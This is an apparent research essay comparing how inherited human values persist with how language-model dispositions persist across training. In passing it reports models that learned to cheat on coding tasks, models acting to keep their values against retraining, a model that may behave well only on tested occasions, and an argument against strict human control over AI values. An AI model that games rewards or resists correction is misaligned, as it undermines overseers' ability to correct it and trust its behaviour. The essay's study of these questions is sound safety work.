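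| Antisemitism from Nazi schooling | Schools and youth groups, 1933–45 | 1945 | The pupils' own beliefs | Unknown | Lasted over 50 years in many pupils, but was much rarer in people born after 1950 | Governments that rejected Nazism left many pupils unchanged |
| East German support for a large state | Communist rule | 1990 | Habit and probably parents | Perhaps high unemployment | Quickly until 2002, then slowly | Life under a new system moved some adults |
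| Immigrants' values | Life in the country of origin | On emigration | Families | Living among people of the same origin | Trust gaps at least halved in five of seven groups by the fourth generation; political gaps in fewer | Ordinary contact weakened many; school bans strengthened German identity |
| Living with parents after marriage | No other support in old age | When pensions arrived | Families | Parents' need for support | Within a generation | Pensions weakened the custom |
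| Running past the coin | A coin that was always at the end | When researchers moved it | Parameters | Nothing | Not at all without retraining | Moving the coin in 2% of training levels cut failures by about two thirds |
| Values planted early in a language model | Invented documents | When later training began | Parameters | Usually nothing | One shrank by about 30%; another collapsed after 164 contrary examples | Training on the same subject changed them most |
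| Talk of goblins | A reward for a playful personality | Around March 2026 | Parameters and saved answers | Probably the reuse of answers in training | Grew in the next model | An instruction suppressed it; the effect of cleaning the data is unknown |
| Misbehaviour after learning to cheat | Coding tasks with loopholes | When safety training began | Parameters | Nothing known | Gone from chats, but up to 70% left in some agent tasks | Permission to cheat during training cut it by 75% to 90% |

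The entries for what renewed the human values are mostly inferences, because nobody can rerun German history without the festivals.

### Where dispositions are kept

The human case closest to a model's fixed parameters is that of the Germans who kept what they had learned in Nazi schools for more than 50 years. But they could have changed their minds at any time, whereas the CoinRun agent's parameters were fixed.

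Human values are also stored outside people's heads. Giuliano reviews research on societies that farmed with ploughs. Ploughing takes strength, so men did most of the fieldwork while women worked at home, and these societies came to disapprove of women working outside the home. In places with this history, fewer women have paid jobs today, even though most people have left farming. Such norms may even have shaped grammar. Galor and co-authors found that languages were more likely to develop grammatical gender where the land suited crops that favoured distinct roles for men and women, and that grammatical gender then helped to pass those roles on.

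A company's stored training data can play a similar role. Retiring the Nerdy personality removed its instructions, but the answers it had shaped remained in the data for the next model to imitate. OpenAI warns that reused answers can also spread a habit through preference training. Removing a disposition therefore requires finding every place that stores it.

### What keeps them going

Copying passes a disposition to people and models that never experienced the conditions that formed it. A child can learn mistrust without meeting a slave raider, and GPT-5.5 talked about goblins without having the Nerdy personality. In both cases, the parts of an example that mattered are hard to separate from the rest. People who boiled maize with ash copied a step that prevented disease, while GPT-5.5 probably picked up goblins along with good answers. Human copying is noisier because a child learns from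 many people and forgets a great deal, whereas a developer can duplicate a model exactly and choose which of its answers the next model is trained on.

Some dispositions keep people from encountering evidence against them. People who mistrust strangers avoid them, and people who refuse vaccines don't find out that the clinic is safe. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, because a model learns only from what it tries. Suppose a developer closes a loophole that a model relies on, and the model attempts an honest solution only once in 1,000 tries. If training samples 16 attempts at each task, about 98% of tasks will include no honest attempt to reinforce. The developer can still fine-tune the model on honest solutions from another source, an option that a mistrustful village lacks.

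Institutions can also sustain a value, and the value can shape the institutions. Nunn and Wantchekon describe a model by Tabellini in which people inherit norms of cooperation from their parents and then vote on how strictly the state enforces the law. In the model, a shock such as slave raiding makes one generation less cooperative, and that generation votes for weaker enforcement. More people then cheat, which gives the next generation good reason to be mistrustful too.

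In several of the experiments on language models, one model helped to train another by scoring its answers or writing its training conversations. If a scoring model shares a fault with the model it scores, it may reward that fault, which would be a machine version of Tabellini's loop, with training in place of voting. The experiments did not test for this. For now, the institutions that preserve a model's behaviour consist mainly of people, such as staff who must agree on a new model spec and users attached to an old model.

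People also defend their values deliberately, as German-American families and churches did when schools stopped teaching in German. Researchers have found that some models, too, act to keep their current values when they believe training would change them.

### How quickly they fade

Some human and machine dispositions seem to persist at similar rates from one generation to the next. The gap in antisemitism between German towns may have kept about 94% of its size each generation. In the chains of models that learned a liking for owls from numbers the previous model generated, each model after the first student kept about 90% of the previous one's trait. But a human generation lasts about 30 years, so the gap between towns would take about 330 years to halve at this rate. If a company trained a new generation of models every six months, the liking for owls would halve in a little over three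 years. The owl figure comes from three chains of one small model, so we can't use it to predict how long a commercial model's habits would last.

East German opinion and the liking for owls both faded quickly at first and more slowly afterwards, though probably for different reasons.

Machine dispositions can also change much more abruptly than any human value in the table. A society changes gradually partly because its members change at different times. In *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior*, Nunn (2022) considers a society in which 80% of people copy the previous generation and 20% work out the best action for themselves. Three generations after conditions change, about half the population still follows the old rule. Another 30% have copied the new rule and may be just as attached to it. Nunn therefore expects disagreement to be widespread and emotional midway through such a change.

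A single model can be divided too, but between situations instead of people, as Anthropic's cheating model was between chats and agent tasks.

### What made them fade

Disuse did surprisingly little to weaken hostility to Jews. Voigtländer and Voth report that until recently Spanish children played a game called "Killing Jews" around Easter, although Spain had had almost no Jews since 1492. England was similarly hostile to Jews between 1290 and 1656, when hardly any lived there. The prejudice was not entirely disused in Spain, though, because children could practise it through the game without ever meeting a Jew.

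A model's dispositions don't weaken from disuse, because its parameters don't decay. Training on another subject can still damage a disposition by interfering with it, as reinforcement learning on coding damaged one model's compassion.

Contrary experience did more to change values. Immigrants' descendants became more trusting as they lived and worked among Americans of other backgrounds, and some East Germans changed their minds as adults. For a model, the equivalent is further training on examples that contradict the disposition. This training worked best when the examples concerned the same subject as the disposition, and it often failed to change the model's behavior in situations that the examples left out.

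Mixing with outsiders can change a population's values quickly. Giavazzi and colleagues compare learning from parents to genetic inheritance and learning from outsiders to an epidemic, in which an attractive attitude can spread within a few generations. Migration also lowered average antisemitism in some German towns without anyone having to change their mind.

A model trained on a mix of good and bad examples does not necessarily average them. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed good conversations with insecure code, the main effect of the good examples was that the model learned when to behave badly.

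The custom of living with parents weakened within a generation of losing its purpose. Most of the machine dispositions don't weaken in this way. The habit of mentioning goblins did not fade in GPT-5.5 when OpenAI retired the personality it came from, because the habit didn't depend on the model expecting a reward for it.

A model that seeks reward for its own sake is an exception. The late version of o3 became much more honest when it believed its grader rewarded honesty, so such a model may be easy to redirect toward good or bad behavior.

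### The comparison with evolution

An older human example has had more influence on thinking about AI safety. Our ancestors often went short of sugar and fat, and sex usually led to children. Natural selection therefore favoured people who enjoyed sugar, fat and sex, but they never acquired the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible. When conditions changed, people kept eating sugar and fat until it made them ill, and used contraception to have sex without having children.

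Some AI safety researchers conclude that training a system on an exact objective won't necessarily make that objective its goal. The system may instead acquire other goals that happened to serve the objective in training, then pursue them in harmful ways once it has more options. Understanding how it was trained may not change those goals. Similarly, men who understand natural selection could father hundreds of children by donating sperm, but very few try.

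Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replies that a person's own learning is a much closer comparison to AI training than natural selection is. Natural selection acted on genes, which build a brain with certain ways of learning and sources of pleasure and pain. Each person then learns values from experience. Selection never adjusted those values directly, whereas training directly adjusts an AI model's parameters, much as experience changes a brain.

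Selection also could not make our ancestors value genetic fitness, because none of them had the concept. Selection can favour a trait only if some individuals already have it. A language model learns about honesty and harm from its training text, so later training can build on those concepts.

Pope also argues that modern people each learned from modern foods, friends and rewards, so they are not ancestral people in new surroundings. In machine-learning terms, ancestral and modern people are the results of two training runs, so differences between them don't show how one trained system behaves when its situation changes. When predicting how training will shape an AI's values, Pope once gave about 60% of the weight to human learning and 4% to evolution, but later gave much more weight to experiments on AI itself.

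Pope acknowledges that human learning does not prove that AI values will be safe. People don't simply pursue whatever is most rewarding. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved, because their existing values forbid it. But those values tend to resemble what they found rewarding earlier in life, so a person who grew up loving dogs will probably want a future with dogs in it. If models are similar, both good and bad early lessons may last.

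Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI safety, questions whether evolution ever had a single goal for people to abandon. Selection favours whichever traits help at the time. In England, pale peppered moths were well hidden from birds until factories blackened the cities, and then dark moths were better hidden. After the air grew cleaner, selection favoured pale moths again. Genetic fitness describes how well a trait is doing in a given place and time, and is not itself the trait that selection favours.

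In Sotala's view, people still want much of what their ancestors wanted, including food, status and children. Contraception is also less of a break with the past than it seems, because people limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before it. Developers can reward the same thing throughout training, so Sotala thinks a model might keep to its goal more reliably than the comparison with evolution suggests.

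CoinRun shows that a constant reward doesn't determine which goal an AI learns, because the reward may fit more than one. Developers also change what they reward between stages of training. Even stable drives can lead to very new actions. Curiosity, compassion and the fear of death are ancient, but only recently could people act on them by eradicating smallpox. An advanced AI with unchanged drives might likewise do things not seen in training. Sotala accepts that an AI's behaviour could shift by some unknown amount, and objects mainly to the claim that human evolution shows the shift will be catastrophic.

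Evolution is therefore weak evidence about how far an AI's values will stray, and the laboratory results are a better guide. Pope's objection doesn't apply in the same way to inherited mistrust or antisemitism, because people learned these. But such values usually pass through many people, which is more like training a chain of models on one another's answers than training a single model.

### Mismatch, real and imagined

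Nunn's account of mismatch requires only a stored rule that once worked, a change in conditions and a delay in updating the rule. It doesn't depend on any claim about evolution's goal. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest light. On a dark beach this is moonlight on the water, but near a city it may be the street lights, which lead them away from the sea.

Inherited beliefs can go out of date in the same way. Americans greatly overestimate how easily people in their country can rise from poverty. Nunn suggests they inherited this belief from the nineteenth century, when moving up was easier in the United States than in Britain, though nobody had tested this explanation directly.

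Nunn sees following an outdated rule for a while as the drawback of a habit that usually helps. Fixed parameters involve a similar trade-off, since a model that had to relearn everything in every conversation would be useless.

Two programmes that Nunn discusses worked by helping people respond to their present situation:

- **School choice in Italy.** Children of immigrants were more likely than equally able Italian children to choose vocational schools, and the gap was larger for boys. Tutoring and career advice closed the boys' gap but had little effect on girls. Nunn infers that the boys' families had brought low expectations of academic schooling from their home countries. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, in which the boys lacked good advice.
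- **Fighting in Chicago.** Boys in dangerous neighbourhoods often had to fight to protect their reputations, a habit that got them into trouble at school. The programme did not tell them that standing up for themselves was wrong. It taught them to stop and consider whether the situation called for it.

In other programmes, planners assumed a mismatch that didn't exist. Balinese rice farmers traditionally coordinated their planting through a religious calendar and a network of water temples. In 1979 a development project required them to plant new varieties as often as possible, regardless of the calendar. Pests then overwhelmed the crop. Neither the farmers nor the planners had known that the old schedule starved the insects by leaving all the fields in an area flooded and unplanted at the same time.

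African governments and aid agencies have also pressed nomadic herders to settle, assuming that their way of life is outdated. Studies of the Turkana and Rendille peoples found that children in settled families were more often stunted and more likely to die. The settled families may have been worse off to begin with, so settling may not have caused the whole difference.

Developers could make the same mistake with a model's odd habits. OpenAI found that most of its model's mentions of frogs were justified, so deleting every mention of an animal from the training data would have removed good answers too. Codex's instruction to mention creatures only when they are relevant is closer to the Chicago programme, because it limits the habit to the right occasions. This approach is riskier for a serious fault such as deception, because a model that learns to behave well only on certain occasions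 may pass every test that resembles those occasions.

### What developers can do to a model

Historians have to use votes, surveys and letters to infer what stored a value, while developers can look inside a model. OpenAI found features that controlled emergent misalignment, and other researchers blocked the transfer of a liking for animals by removing one vector. These methods are far from complete, but nothing comparable exists for norms that people inherit.

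Developers can also compare exact copies of a model, whereas Nunn and Wantchekon had to rely on people who had moved away from their ancestral homelands. A developer who has saved earlier snapshots can return to one from before the fault appeared. This discards everything the model learned afterwards, and works only if the developer knows roughly when the fault began.

Retraining a model is also quick. OpenAI needed only 35 short training steps to remove almost all the misaligned answers caused by training on insecure code, whereas some East German opinions have barely changed in 15 years.

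In one respect, human societies are better protected, because the minority who work things out for themselves can set an example for the rest. Copies of a model all have the same parameters, so if one has a fault, they all do. A company that wants an independent view has to train a different model or ask people.

### Lessons for correction

Correcting a model does little good if something keeps renewing the bad habit. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain the habit. Each new model inherits it at 60% of its predecessor's rate, and an unnoticed reward adds 4 percentage points, so the rate stays at 10%. If the company trains the habit out of one model completely but leaves the reward in place, the next three models will have it in 4%, 6.4% and 7.8% of their answers. If the company only removes the reward, the rates will be 6%, 3.6% and 2.2%. Doing both is best, but removing the reward matters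 more in the long run.

When it is unclear whether a behavior is left over from the past or a response to present conditions, a remedy that works in both cases is especially useful. Nunn gives the example of recruiting more Black doctors in the United States. If Black patients' mistrust is left over from past abuse, these doctors may help to overcome it, and if doctors still treat Black patients worse, having more Black doctors should make that less common. Similarly, closing a loophole in a coding task removes a present reward for cheating and stops training from strengthening an old habit.

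Tests for a disposition need to include situations like those in which it formed. The agent tasks that exposed Anthropic's cheating model may have been such situations. Likewise, a survey in Cameroon and Gabon that asked only about trust in neighbours and the police would have missed the mistrust of medicine that colonial doctors left behind. If developers don't know where a fault came from, they should test the model on as many kinds of task as they can, including some that contain incidental features of the training data.

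Inherited data need cleaning before a new model learns from them. Companies could record which model produced each example and what reward that model was trained on, so that when they find a bad reward they can find the answers it influenced. Filtering by words or meaning is not enough if traits can pass through unrelated text. Tang and colleagues' experiments suggest that taking examples from a model with a different base from the new model's would help, but it would not remove an openly stated attitude, which any model can learn by reading.

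Correcting a fault early limits how far it spreads, as the goblins that reached GPT-5.5 show. An early correction may also be more likely to last, since Huang and colleagues found that models relearned a fault faster if they had first been trained on it for longer.

In Nunn's society where 80% of people copy the previous generation, winning over half of those who still follow the old rule in the first generation after the change prevents about twice as much mismatch as doing so in the fourth. This is because more people still follow the rule early on, and more would go on to copy them. Acting early here means acting soon after a fault appears. Developers don't have to instil every good value at the start of pretraining, since the effects of documents added near the end lasted almost as well.

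### When a lasting value is mistaken

The methods that make a good value last would probably also make a bad one last, as Jagadeesh and colleagues warned. For instance, varied training examples and long reinforcement learning may entrench both safe and harmful behaviour.

Human traditions involve the same difficulty. Nunn argues that tradition works because people hold to it without checking it against every new piece of evidence. This protects useful knowledge that nobody can explain, such as how to prepare maize or when to plant rice, but also prejudice. Nunn thinks confirmation bias helps make tradition effective, and the same bias may have made Nazi lessons more persuasive to children in places that were already antisemitic.

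One response is to make willingness to accept correction a model's most durable value, so that people can still fix mistakes in the others. OpenAI included openness to correction among the traits it rewarded. But the model's values then depend on the people correcting it, who may be wrong or malicious, and a model that accepts every change will accept harmful ones. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues instead that people should let digital minds change their values about as much as human descendants would have changed theirs, partly because strict human control could prolong the faults of human culture.

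Developers can keep the option of undoing a value without settling that argument. Before any training meant to make the value permanent, they can save a snapshot of the model and test the value in unfamiliar situations. If the value later turns out to be mistaken, they can return to the snapshot and repeat any useful training that came after it.
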